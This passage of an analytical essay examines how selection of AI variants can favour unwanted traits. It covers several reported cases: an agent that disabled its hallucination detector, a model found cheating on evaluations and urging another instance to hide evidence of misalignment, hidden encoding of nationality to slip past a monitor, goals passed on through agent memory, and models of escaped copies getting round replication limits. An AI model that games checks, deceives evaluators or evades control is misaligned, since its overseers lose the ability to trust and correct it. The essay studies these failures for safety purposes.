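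| Line | How breeders chose the parents | Mortality in 12-hen cages |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Productivity in single-bird cages | 89% |
| Control | No selection | 54% |
| Group-selected | Survival and egg production of family groups | 20% |

The commercial hens laid best when each lived alone, and the group-selected hens laid best in cages of twelve. A hen caged alone has no other bird to peck, so pecking could not have affected the commercial breeders' scores. When housed together, the commercial hens died far more often than the control hens did, which suggests that selection for individual laying had, as a side effect, made the birds more dangerous to one another.

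The comparison has weaknesses. The commercial and group-selected lines had different breeders and histories, and the group score counted survival as well as eggs. The researchers also left beaks intact and lights at full strength to let the behaviour show fully, so ordinary farms would have lost fewer birds.

A later experiment isolates the effect of grouping better. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, selected two populations for weight at 43 days, using the same statistical method, selection intensity and amount of feed. Each cage held 16 birds, from a single sire family in one population and from different families in the other. In the family cages, the scores of a bird's relatives reflected how the family's members treated one another. Over 17 rounds of selection, weight rose by 1.30 grams a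 round in the family cages and 0.13 grams in the mixed cages. Mortality was 6.6 per cent in the family cages and 8.5 per cent in the mixed cages.

The quail data also show why selection in the mixed cages achieved so little. Muir and his co-authors estimated a direct genetic variance of 24.6 and a covariance of −1.2 between direct and social effects. Each bird had 15 cage mates, so the response to individual selection among unrelated birds depends on 24.6 − 15 × 1.2 = 6.6. On these estimates, harm to cage mates cancels nearly three-quarters of the benefit of choosing birds that grow well.

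In all these experiments people chose every parent, so the birds were domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense. The experiments differed in what information the score contained. Scoring families or cages lets breeders select against pecking without watching for it, because the total reflects the damage. A restricted index lacks this advantage, since someone must identify and measure the harmful trait. In principle, breeders can also count pecks and select against them directly. Ellen and colleagues report that this reduced feather pecking after three generations, but they consider counting pecks too time-consuming for practical breeding.

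AI developers could copy the method by filling a shared computing cluster with copies of one variant and scoring their combined output. An agent that starves its neighbours of processor time would then lower its own lineage's score. This is easier with software than with poultry because the copies can be identical, and Ellen and colleagues show that selection in groups of clones always moves a socially affected trait in the intended direction. But a group score counts only harm within the group, and it favours any cooperation that raises the total, which could include concealing each other's mistakes from an evaluator.

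### Harris's model of capability and deception

The hens' pecking could spread only because it was correlated with laying. Harris's mathematical model covers a case in which an unwanted trait spreads because the score itself rewards it.

Harris represents all the designs that self-designing AI programs could produce as an infinite tree with one program at its root. Each program has a fixed probability of proposing each of its possible successors, and no line of descent returns to an earlier design. A program's fitness is the computing power people allocate to its descendants. Success over many generations depends on what Harris calls the *lineage exponent*, the long-run geometric average of the mean fitness of a program's descendants.

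Fitness in such a system can fall as well as rise. Harris shows that mean fitness will converge on the maximum that any program in the tree can reach or approach if two further conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper bound, and the system must satisfy what he calls *η-locking*, which means that every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and can only produce further identical copies. If η is 0.05, at least 5 per cent of the computing power that a program's descendants receive goes to locked copies. These copies preserve each good design that appears, and the best of them gradually outgrow everything else.

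Harris applies this result to evaluators who can be fooled. He gives each program a capability component and a deception component, and assumes that fitness is their sum:

**fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deception**

He also assumes that the two components vary independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. Under these assumptions, evolution maximises both components, because total fitness converges on its maximum, which is the sum of the highest possible contributions from capability and deception. Neither contribution can exceed its own maximum, so the total can only reach that sum if both contributions reach theirs.

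Even a small reward for deception is enough for deceptive lineages to take over. Suppose capability can contribute at most 10 units of fitness and deception at most 1. An honest lineage with full capability has a fitness of 10, and an equally capable lineage that also deceives has 11. If the two start in equal numbers and copy themselves exactly, the deceptive lineage will outnumber the honest one by about 117 to 1 after 50 generations. With a smaller reward, the deceptive lineage would still take over, but more slowly.

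The conclusion depends on assumptions, some of which are doubtful. If deception used up effort that a program could have spent on useful work, no program could maximise both, and the best attainable total might involve little deception. If evaluators got better at spotting deception and withdrew resources from programs they caught, deception could lower a program's total, and the same mathematics would favour honesty. Other assumptions could make the model underestimate deception. For example, it treats capability and deception as independent, but a more capable program is probably also better at deceiving people. Harris acknowledges that his model leaves out communication between AI systems, merging of code, and any adjustment by programs to human behaviour. The result also concerns the limit after unlimited generations, so it isn't enough to predict how much deception there would be after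 ten or a hundred.

Even a score that tracks usefulness well on average might not be safe. As a population's fitness converges on its maximum, its average usefulness converges on the value that goes with maximum fitness, provided that a program's expected usefulness varies continuously with its fitness and has a lower limit. But if a single bad program could cause unlimited harm, expected usefulness can remain disastrous even as fitness converges, because a few bad programs may keep appearing.

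Harris provisionally advises bounding fitness and basing it on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. He thinks this could remove the selection pressure for deceiving human evaluators, but says it would not remove *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its score without doing what the designer wanted.

### Automatic scoring in the Darwin Gödel Machine

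The Darwin Gödel Machine, over which Boudry and the PNAS authors disagreed, comes close to following this advice, because automatic tests score its agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe each iteration of the method as follows:

1. **Choose a parent.** The software picks an agent from an archive. Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and agents that already have many offspring are less likely to. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
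2. **Propose a change.** The parent examines the logs of its own test runs and proposes a feature to add.
3. **Write a successor.** The parent edits a copy of its own code. The language model that powers it stays the same.
4. **Test it.** The software runs the new agent on 10 programming tasks and gives promising agents more.
5. **Archive it.** The new agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase.

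The agents could not change the software that chose parents and maintained the archive. The archive kept old agents available as parents, so a bad modification didn't erase the design it came from. Harris's locked copies serve a similar purpose.

Zhang and colleagues started with a simple agent that could run commands and edit files. After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the best agent solved 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark and the starting agent 14.2 per cent. The agents had acquired more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best.

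Much of this gain was real skill. The best agent from the SWE-bench run had not been selected on Polyglot, yet it scored 28.9 per cent there, nearly matching the best agent from the Polyglot run. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, with the best Polyglot agent scoring 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the agents, but they warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could amplify misaligned behaviour over successive generations.

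A further experiment showed a weakness of automatic scoring. The language model sometimes wrote as though it had used a software tool when it hadn't, and made up the results. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 iterations to reduce this fault, using an automatic detector and a score from 0 to 2. One agent reached 1.67 by making real improvements. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. Against its instructions, it had changed its code in a way that made the detector ineffective, without fixing the fault.

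The researchers call this *objective hacking*. It happened even though they had hidden the detector's code from the agents while the agents modified themselves, and they found it was more common when they didn't hide the code. Since the system favours high-scoring parents, cheating also gave the agent a better chance of leaving descendants than an honest, lower score would have.

Harris's proof applies to this case with only a change of labels. If fitness is the sum of contributions from capability and from exploiting the scorer, then under his other assumptions evolution maximises both. Replacing a human judge with a program changes which weaknesses agents can exploit. That may still be worthwhile, because a developer can fix a faulty test more easily than a human tendency to believe confident explanations. Some automatic tests, such as software that checks every step of a mathematical proof,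 also leave little room for exploitation. But most work people want from AI is harder to check, and an agent that learns to look for flaws in its tests may carry that habit over to other tasks.

### When the scorer has to define cheating

The difficulty is greater with more capable systems. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR's main measure, the *50 per cent time horizon*, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had previously evaluated with the same type of agent software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies to raise the measured result.

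The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted those attempts. Counting them as failures, METR's standard method, gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It believes, based partly on other benchmark results, that the model's abilities in software and research are not significantly beyond those of other leading models.

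METR was evaluating a model, not choosing one to copy, but a developer could use such a score for selection. A hypothetical model that never cheats and has a time horizon of 20 hours would beat GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating counted as failure, but lose under either of the other two rules. The choice of rule would therefore determine which model was copied, even if a computer did all the scoring.

A score like this one still relies on human judgement, because people write the rules for what counts as cheating, and they or their detection software classify runs under those rules. METR notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats.

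Developers could combine the two kinds of scoring by having automatic tests rank the variants and people examine the winners before copying them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the record of every code change let researchers trace how the perfect score came about. But if reviewers decide which variants are copied, the ability to get past reviewers contributes to fitness, and Harris's original problem returns. Counting detected cheating as failure has the same drawback, because a variant that cheats undetected still gets full marks.

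METR's report gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, and the incidents OpenAI shared included some in which the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR nonetheless found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was overt enough for OpenAI to catch and report. It would worry more if future models misbehaved much less visibly, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR says an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't rule this out. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

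## Scoring within closed episodes

Unlike cheating on a test, which helps an agent immediately, many of the behaviours that critics fear most help it later. An agent that collects passwords, hoards computing power or wins an operator's trust usually gives something up now for a future advantage. Developers close episodes to remove that advantage. If the reset after each run fully restores a variant's files, memory and surroundings, nothing the variant did to prepare for later runs can raise its score in them.

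*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) describes a theoretical agent, BoMAI, built on this principle. The agent works in a closed room, and opening the door ends the episode. It chooses each action to maximise its reward in the current episode only. Gaining power outside the room is useless to it, because the door must open first, and by then nothing can change the episode's rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to increase its total reward, has an incentive to seek power over the outside world because that power could give it control of its own future rewards.

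The argument also requires the agent to believe that plans involving the outside world won't increase its reward. An earlier version of the paper, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), argues that BoMAI should eventually learn this, because its predictions about the actions it actually takes become almost perfectly accurate. The later version points out that even an agent with such accurate predictions might be unsure about the results of something it has never tried, such as tricking the operator into starting some process after the operator leaves the room.

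### Short scoring horizons and long-term aims

A developer who scores variants over a short period may still get variants with long-term aims. *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines the "incentivized episode" as the period over which training pushes a model to improve its results. This period may differ from what a developer would naturally call an episode, such as one conversation. A "beyond-episode goal" concerns what happens after the incentivized episode ends.

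*Scheming AIs* describes two ways a model could acquire such a goal. The goal could arise by chance, before it affects how the model behaves in training. Training could also instil the goal because a model that has it would try to score well, expecting a high score now to bring itself, or other AI systems, more power later.

One variant might aim only for a high current score, while another aims for influence next year and predicts that high-scoring variants will be copied. Both try to score well, so a closed episode may not reveal any difference between them. Selection then does not favour the second variant, but cannot remove it either. Closed episodes therefore remove the reward for long-term plans without guaranteeing that no variant has them.

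### How selection restores a longer horizon

Even the reward for long-term plans can return if the developer selects among variants over more than one episode. Suppose a variant can take one of two actions:

- **Action A** pays 1 in every episode.
- **Action B** pays 0.8 and adds 0.5 to the payoff of the next episode, for example by leaving useful files in the workspace.

A learner that adjusts its behaviour to raise its score in the current episode will choose A, which scores 0.2 more. Suppose, however, that the developer runs each variant for two episodes without clearing the workspace, and copies the variant with the higher total. A variant that always takes A scores 2.0. One that always takes B scores 0.8 in the first episode and 1.3 in the second, totalling 2.1. Selection now favours B, even though neither variant has planned beyond the current episode. Over ten episodes, the totals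 are 10 for A and 12.5 for B.

Scoring each episode separately doesn't solve the problem if the workspace persists. B loses the first comparison by 0.8 to 1.0, but if it survives that round, it wins every later one by 1.3 to 1.0 because its score includes the benefit of an earlier investment. A full reset removes that benefit, so B scores 0.8 every time and loses.

If a reset is impractical, the developer can instead reassign workspaces at random among the variants after every episode. Suppose there are ten variants, of which one takes B and nine take A. The B variant has a one-in-ten chance of getting its own improved workspace back, which adds 0.05 on average, so its expected total over two episodes is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.05 = 1.65. Each A variant has the same chance of receiving that workspace, and its expected total is 2.05. B loses again because the variant that takes it gives up score to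 improve a workspace that its rivals are equally likely to receive.

Swapping workspaces works only if the variants that swap compete with each other. If the developer compares a group of ten B variants with a group of ten A variants, the B group wins with an average score of 2.1 against 2.0, however often its members swap. Family cages had a similar effect in the poultry experiments, because birds that were good for their cage mates raised their own family's score.

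### Short-sighted learners in a population

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether an outer selection loop has this effect on real learning algorithms. They focused on systems that improve their results by changing the data they later receive. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its users like, or by driving away users who are hard to predict. A short-sighted learner has no reason to drive users away, because the benefit comes later.

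One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. The reward depends on the agent's current action and its previous one:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the agents' learning rule to ignore all future rewards, so a properly short-sighted agent should defect. Cooperation counted as failure in this test because it meant the agent was giving up reward now for reward later.

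The outer loop was *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and selects among them. After a set number of steps, called the interval, the software ranked the learners by their reward on the last step. It replaced the worst 20 per cent with copies of learners from the best 20 per cent, then randomly changed settings such as the learning rate. The copies included what each learner had learned as well as its settings, so the outer loop could select directly for a tendency to cooperate.

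The agents almost never learned to cooperate without the outer loop, but often did with it, especially when the population was large and the interval short. A large population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative agents, and a short interval provides more chances to copy them. The researchers hadn't changed the rewards or made any individual learner more far-sighted.

Agents sometimes learned to cooperate even when the interval was a single step, so a longer scoring period can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperation because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, and so tends to be in the better state. Action B benefits in the same way when a developer scores each episode separately but doesn't reset the workspace between episodes.

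Two further experiments distinguished between these explanations. The first used a different outer loop, which maximised total reward over the interval, and it produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. The second had no outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, again ignoring future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, it mostly saw the reward for cooperating when it had just cooperated and the reward for defecting when it had just defected, which made cooperation look better than it was. This happened only when the researchers gave the agent a particular artificial memory and starting state, so the result shows that the failure is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

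A simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article gave similar results. The researchers programmed users to become more interested in the topics they were shown, and to use the service more or less depending on how well the articles suited them. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. It caused more change than ordinary training only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, and caused less change at lower accuracies. This suggests that a developer who tests for the problem in weak systems could miss it.

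### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is *context swapping*. They trained several learners in separate copies of an environment and moved each learner to a different copy after every step. A learner that cooperated therefore increased the next reward of the learner that took its place, making that rival more likely to be copied.

In both simple tests, one of which was the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. It also stopped the Q-learning agents from cooperating more than half the time. It worked less well with ten learners and an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

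In the news simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in users, and it made recommenders without the outer loop learn more slowly. The copies of the service had developed different audiences, so the best recommendations in one could be wrong in another. Swapping therefore suits environments that stay similar and don't affect each other. In many situations where an agent can greatly change its surroundings, the environments don't stay similar.

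The experiments used very small models, so they can't show how often the problem occurs in large ones. But they show that inspecting the inner learning rule isn't enough to establish that a training process is short-sighted. A developer also has to examine every process that chooses which models to keep, including selection by hand.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

Some developers deliberately score agents over a longer horizon. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours agents with high benchmark scores as parents, but an agent that programs well may be poor at producing better programmers. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, credit an agent for its descendants' results as well as its own. They call the quantity they want to estimate *clade-metaproductivity*, after "clade", the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

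Their estimate is the share of tests passed across the whole lineage:

**estimated potential = tests passed by the lineage / tests taken by the lineage**

Suppose agent X passes 6 of its 10 tests, but its descendants pass only 10 of 40. Agent Y passes 4 of 10, and its descendants pass 26 of 40. Individual scores rank X higher, but pooling each agent's results with its descendants' ranks Y higher, with 30 of 50 against 16 of 50. For each agent, the software draws a plausible success rate at random, with more spread where there have been fewer tests, and breeds from the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few tests therefore has a chance of being chosen even when another has a higher ratio.

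Wang and colleagues measured how well different estimates correlated with the best score that an agent's descendants reached, leaving out the results that would have made their own estimate circular. When they gave more weight to agents with more tests, the correlation on 60 SWE-bench tasks was 0.778 for their estimate and 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Without the weighting, the correlations were much closer, at 0.512 and 0.406.

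The best agent from the new method solved 56.7 per cent of the 60 tasks, compared with 53.3 per cent for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a difference of two tasks. The new method used less than half the processor time, 517 hours compared with 1,231, although part of the saving probably came from running tests and modifications in parallel. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later score of 78.3 per cent on the same 60 tasks, but that system used a different language model, so the comparison provides little evidence about how to choose parents.

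Wang and colleagues assume that the test environment resets between trials, so each test is a closed episode. Benefits can still carry over from one episode to the next because successors inherit an agent's changes to its own code. An agent that lowered its own score by working on better editing tools could still become a favoured parent, which is the equivalent of taking action B. The researchers want this, but their method would also credit an ancestor for a hidden trick that helped its descendants fool the tests. Harris's lineage exponent also measures success by what descendants achieve, so his result about deception is more relevant to this method than to one that scores each agent alone.

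### Rewarding one step at a time

A different approach shortens the horizon within a single episode. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), deals with *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets an undeserved reward through two or more steps that work only in combination. People may not recognise the plan from any one step.

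In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA replaces those later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

- **Ordinary training:** value of an action = reward now + expected later rewards
- **MONA:** value of an action = reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer approves an action if it looks useful for the rest of the task, so the agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance. The agent has no incentive to set up a trick that would raise its reward two steps later unless the first step already looks good to the overseer.

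Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three environments:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write simple tests that bad code could pass. With MONA, the model got a lower measured reward but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.
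- **Loan applications.** A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and then decided from the rewritten text whether to lend. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the rewarded decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. With MONA, the decisions did not depend on nationality.
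- **Blocks and a camera.** In a simple grid, an agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this happen. With a long horizon, the agent learned to block the camera and push in a second block. With a horizon of one step, it did not.

In the first two environments, MONA and ordinary training received the same rewards at each step and differed only in their optimisation horizon, which is good evidence that the short horizon prevented the cheating. But those episodes had only two steps, and the researchers designed all three environments to make multi-step cheating possible, so the results don't show how MONA would perform on long, realistic tasks.

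MONA stops working if the approval depends on results. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers calculated the approval by giving each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and scoring its decision. The model being trained learned to put the nationality back into its summaries, because the fixed copy responded to it. An outer selection loop could cause the same problem. If a developer trained many agents with MONA and then copied those with the best final results, any that had stumbled on a multi-step trick would be among the most likely to be copied.

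An agent trained with MONA can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, or by cheating in a single step, such as writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge, but acknowledge that this could severely restrict a very capable system. They also say that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't pursue long-term plans it acquired in some other way.

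MONA's main drawback is that agents will miss good strategies that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. A developer can compromise by letting the agent optimise over several steps and relying on approval beyond that. In the grid experiment, a longer horizon tended to improve performance, particularly when the approval was unreliable, but it also made the agent more likely to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, whose cheating they think developers can still detect and correct.

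### What a reset has to clear

In a genetic algorithm, resetting an episode can be as simple as clearing some variables. Modern AI agents leave information in many more places. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) identifies memory, lists of unfinished tasks, permissions, credentials, records shared between agents, and triggers that determine when an agent acts. A reset that clears the memory but leaves a password in place still lets one episode affect the next.

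In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could pass on a harmful goal through its notes. They gave one agent a prompt that made it misaligned and put it in a situation where it couldn't act on its goal. A second agent, with an ordinary prompt and an unrelated task, then started a new session with access to the first agent's memory. In one scenario, the first agent's goal was to delete a folder, but it lacked permission, so it left a note. The second agent had permission and deleted the folder, which held the only copy of the team's operating instructions.

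Across 20 scenarios and 11 models, the second agent carried out the goal in 58 per cent of runs when the first agent's prompt stated the goal explicitly, and in 18 per cent when the prompt described only the first agent's values. Goals could also persist through 100 sessions of unrelated work. Das and colleagues had to induce the misalignment because current models don't generally pursue such goals, so these figures measure how well notes transmit a goal, not how often agents form one.

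Their tests of defences show why a partial reset is unreliable. In the combinations of scenario and model used for this comparison, the goal got through in 71 per cent of runs with no defence. Having another language model check the notes reduced this to 34 per cent. Removing the memory tool still left 11 per cent, because agents wrote their goals in ordinary files instead.

Episodes can also leak into each other while they are still running. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through shared infrastructure, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Clearing the surroundings after each run would not have prevented this, because the runs overlapped. Some agents took part in experiments that, like action B, risked their own results to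 benefit others, in this case by gathering information for them. The investigation doesn't show that selection had favoured this behaviour, but if developers had copied the agents that benefited, the sacrifice could have affected which agents left successors.

Stored information can also change without selection. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent's memory drifts from the facts as software repeatedly summarises it, and how accumulated errors can shift the agent away from its original instructions. This drift belongs to the second term of the Price equation, which covers changes during copying. Resetting the agent to a fixed starting memory prevents such errors from accumulating, even if they don't affect the score.

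Every reset has a cost, and the cost depends on what the developer clears:

| What persists | How it links episodes | What a full reset costs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory files | Later runs read earlier notes, including any goals in them | The agent loses what it has learned about its users and its work |
| Shared repositories and services | Agents find what other runs have left there | Each run needs its own copy, and agents can't build on each other's work |
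| Permissions and credentials | Access gained in one run remains usable in the next | People or software must grant access again for each task |
| Training data | One variant's outputs shape its successors | The developer gives up useful data or has to filter it |
| Choice of parents | Descendants' results decide which ancestors the developer breeds from | The search may take longer to find good agents |

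These drawbacks are greatest for work that doesn't divide into separate jobs. *Artificial Id* (2026) distinguishes an agent that pursues one assigned objective for several days from an agent whose state persists after the objective is finished. The first can still have a long closed episode, but the second has no natural point at which to reset. *Artificial Id* argues that persistent agents could be valuable for physical systems, where equipment fails, and for defending computer networks, where attackers keep returning. A network defender that forgot every previous attack would be much less useful.

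For agents that must remember something, *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence", with separate controls on what an agent may write, keep, retrieve and delete. This is a weaker safeguard than resetting memory, because a reviewer can miss a harmful note, as the automatic checker in Das and colleagues' experiment often did. A developer could limit the damage by allowing persistent memory in deployed agents but not in the runs that decide which variants to copy. Selection would then be less likely to reward actions in one episode that improve results in later ones, but the developer would learn less about how variants behave with memory.

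## Limits on copying and population growth

A reset restores only the environment that the developer controls. If a variant starts a copy of itself on another computer during the run, that copy survives the reset, and whatever helped the variant make the copy has raised its fitness without affecting its score. Developers use replication limits to prevent this, so that only they decide how many copies exist and where they run.

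### Forms of the limit

A developer can limit copying in several ways, often in combination:

- **Central copying.** One program outside the variants makes every copy, as in a genetic algorithm.
- **Fixed population size.** A new variant can enter only when an old one leaves.
- **Caps on generations or sub-agents.** An agent may start a set number of helpers, and the line of helpers must end after a set number of generations.
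- **No access to weights.** A variant runs without permission to read the files that hold its own weights.

A fixed population size stops growth but does not weaken selection. In a population held at 100, each extra copy of one variant replaces a copy of another. The cap still limits how many variants can do harm at once and how many chances there are for one to escape.

A cap on how many sub-agents each agent may start limits the total population only if the number of generations is also capped. If each agent may start three sub-agents and the lineage must stop after four generations, one agent can produce at most 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 descendants. If each agent may start only two but nobody limits the generations, the twentieth generation alone can have more than a million members. The developer also has to store the generation count where agents can't edit it. If each agent kept the count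 in its own notes, a lineage that lost the count would keep growing after the others had stopped.

Withholding an agent's weights from it blocks only one kind of copying. The agent may still be able to start another instance on a service that already hosts the same model, and give it its notes and code. The new instance counts as a descendant because it inherits these. Withholding weights also achieves little if anyone can download them.

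### A reproduction centre for robots

*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) gives a detailed proposal for central copying of robots that reproduce and evolve in the real world. Each robot has a digital specification, comparable to DNA. Software mutates one robot's specification or mixes those of two parents, and machines then build the offspring from 3D-printed parts and ready-made components such as batteries and sensors.

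Three risks have been described for robots that can reproduce. The first is that a large enough population could use up space, energy or raw materials, even if no single robot was dangerous or clever. The second is that robots bred for a task might do it harmfully, for example by cutting up car tyres for the rubber. The third is that robots might become so capable that they end up arranging people's lives. A limit on numbers addresses the first risk directly, but it helps with the others only if someone also inspects the offspring.

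Eiben and his co-authors propose that robots should be able to reproduce only at one or a few centres. Staff there could count the robots and cap daily production. They could check each new robot's specification before building it, destroy any specification that failed, and test each finished robot before releasing it. A "kill switch" would shut down reproduction and so halt evolution.

Such a switch stops births, but existing robots would keep working until somebody collected them or they wore out. In their earlier paper on embodied evolution, Eiben and colleagues distinguished a kill switch, which shuts down the whole system, from a "freeze switch", which stops further evolution without killing the population. The switch at the reproduction centre is roughly a freeze switch. A developer of software agents would need both kinds, because an agent that has stopped reproducing can still use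 the computers and passwords it holds.

The 2021 proposal also covers ways evolving robots might get around the centre. They might find another way to reproduce, which the proposal treats as very unlikely, though conceivable. As a precaution, people could control the supply of some ingredient that every robot needs. The proposal treats it as more realistic that robots would stop sharing their operating data and so avoid monitoring. A compulsory recorder, like those in aircraft, could partly prevent this. Designers could also try to give robots values that made them unwilling to reproduce on their own, but values can change as a population evolves, so the centre would have to check every new robot for them.

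Evolving robots might be most useful in places such as deep mines and other planets, where they could adapt on the spot, but a distant centre would be least convenient there. Copying an AI model, by contrast, requires no factory, only the weights and a computer powerful enough to run them. Computing power is therefore AI's closest equivalent to an ingredient whose supply people could control.

### When escaped copies die out and when they don't

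If a limit occasionally fails, the outcome depends on how many successors each escaped copy leaves, on average, before someone deletes it. Epidemiologists do the same calculation for animal viruses that can infect people but spread poorly among them. The reasoning below follows *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases* (Antia, Regoes and colleagues, 2003), which treats the infections as a *branching process*, where each individual independently leaves a random number of successors.

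Suppose monitoring is good enough that each escaped copy leaves 0.9 successors on average. The founder then leaves 0.9 copies, those leave 0.81, and so on:

**1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10**

If each copy leaves 0.9 successors on average, one escape yields an average of ten copies in all, counting the founder, and the line eventually dies out. The total is very sensitive to monitoring when the average number of successors is close to 1. It is 2 copies if each leaves 0.5 successors and 100 if each leaves 0.99.

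New escapes can keep the escaped population growing even though every line in it is dying out. Suppose the authorised population starts with one agent and doubles every generation, and in each generation one authorised agent in a million also produces an escaped copy. The number of escaped copies is then 0.9 times the previous number, plus the new escapes. By generation 30 there are over a billion authorised agents, and the number of escaped copies is:

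**2³⁰ / (1,000,000 × (2 − 0.9)) ≈ 980**

From then on, the escaped population doubles along with the authorised one. More generally, *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves that if a growing authorised population keeps producing unauthorised copies, those copies can accumulate without limit even though each leaves fewer than one successor on average. Fixing the size of the authorised population prevents this. If it is held at a million, one copy escapes per generation and the escaped population levels off at about ten.

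Escaped copies may also change. Suppose each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of turning into a type that leaves 1.5 successors on average, with the number varying according to a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts. Even this type can die out early through bad luck. Its chance of founding a lasting line, s, satisfies s = 1 − e^(−1.5s), which gives about 0.58. One escape produces ten copies on average, so it has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of producing the new type:

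**10 × 0.001 × 0.58 ≈ 0.006**

A single escape therefore has about a 0.6 per cent chance of founding a lasting line. The chance that at least one escape does so is about even after 120 escapes and above 99 per cent after a thousand. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* simulates the same sequence for a virus. Each time a line dies out, the simulation starts again with a new infection from animals, until one line adapts and spreads.

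Reducing the average number of successors helps even when it is already below 1. If better monitoring lowered the average from 0.9 to 0.5, each escape would produce an average of two copies instead of ten, and the probability that at least one of a thousand escapes would start a lasting line would fall to about 69 per cent. Preventing nine-tenths of the escapes instead would lower that probability further, to below 45 per cent.

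All these rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for AI systems. The calculation also assumes that the averages stay constant, that escaped copies never run out of computers to reach, and that adaptation takes only one change. *Insights into the Evolution and Emergence of a Novel Infectious Disease* models a virus that adapts in two steps, through an intermediate strain. If escaped copies also needed two changes, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance, and the intermediate type still left 0.9 successors, a thousand escapes would have only a 5 or 6 per cent chance of founding a lasting line. Alexander and Day (2010), in *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, show that the pattern of contacts between hosts also matters, and that the riskiest pattern depends on how well the pathogen spreads at first.

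Unlike viruses, copies of one AI model share the same weaknesses, so a single defence might stop all thousand escapes, and the 99 per cent figure would then be too high. But viruses mutate blindly, whereas a capable agent might look for a change that helped it spread, and a 1-in-1,000 chance could then be far too low.

### What replication tests have measured

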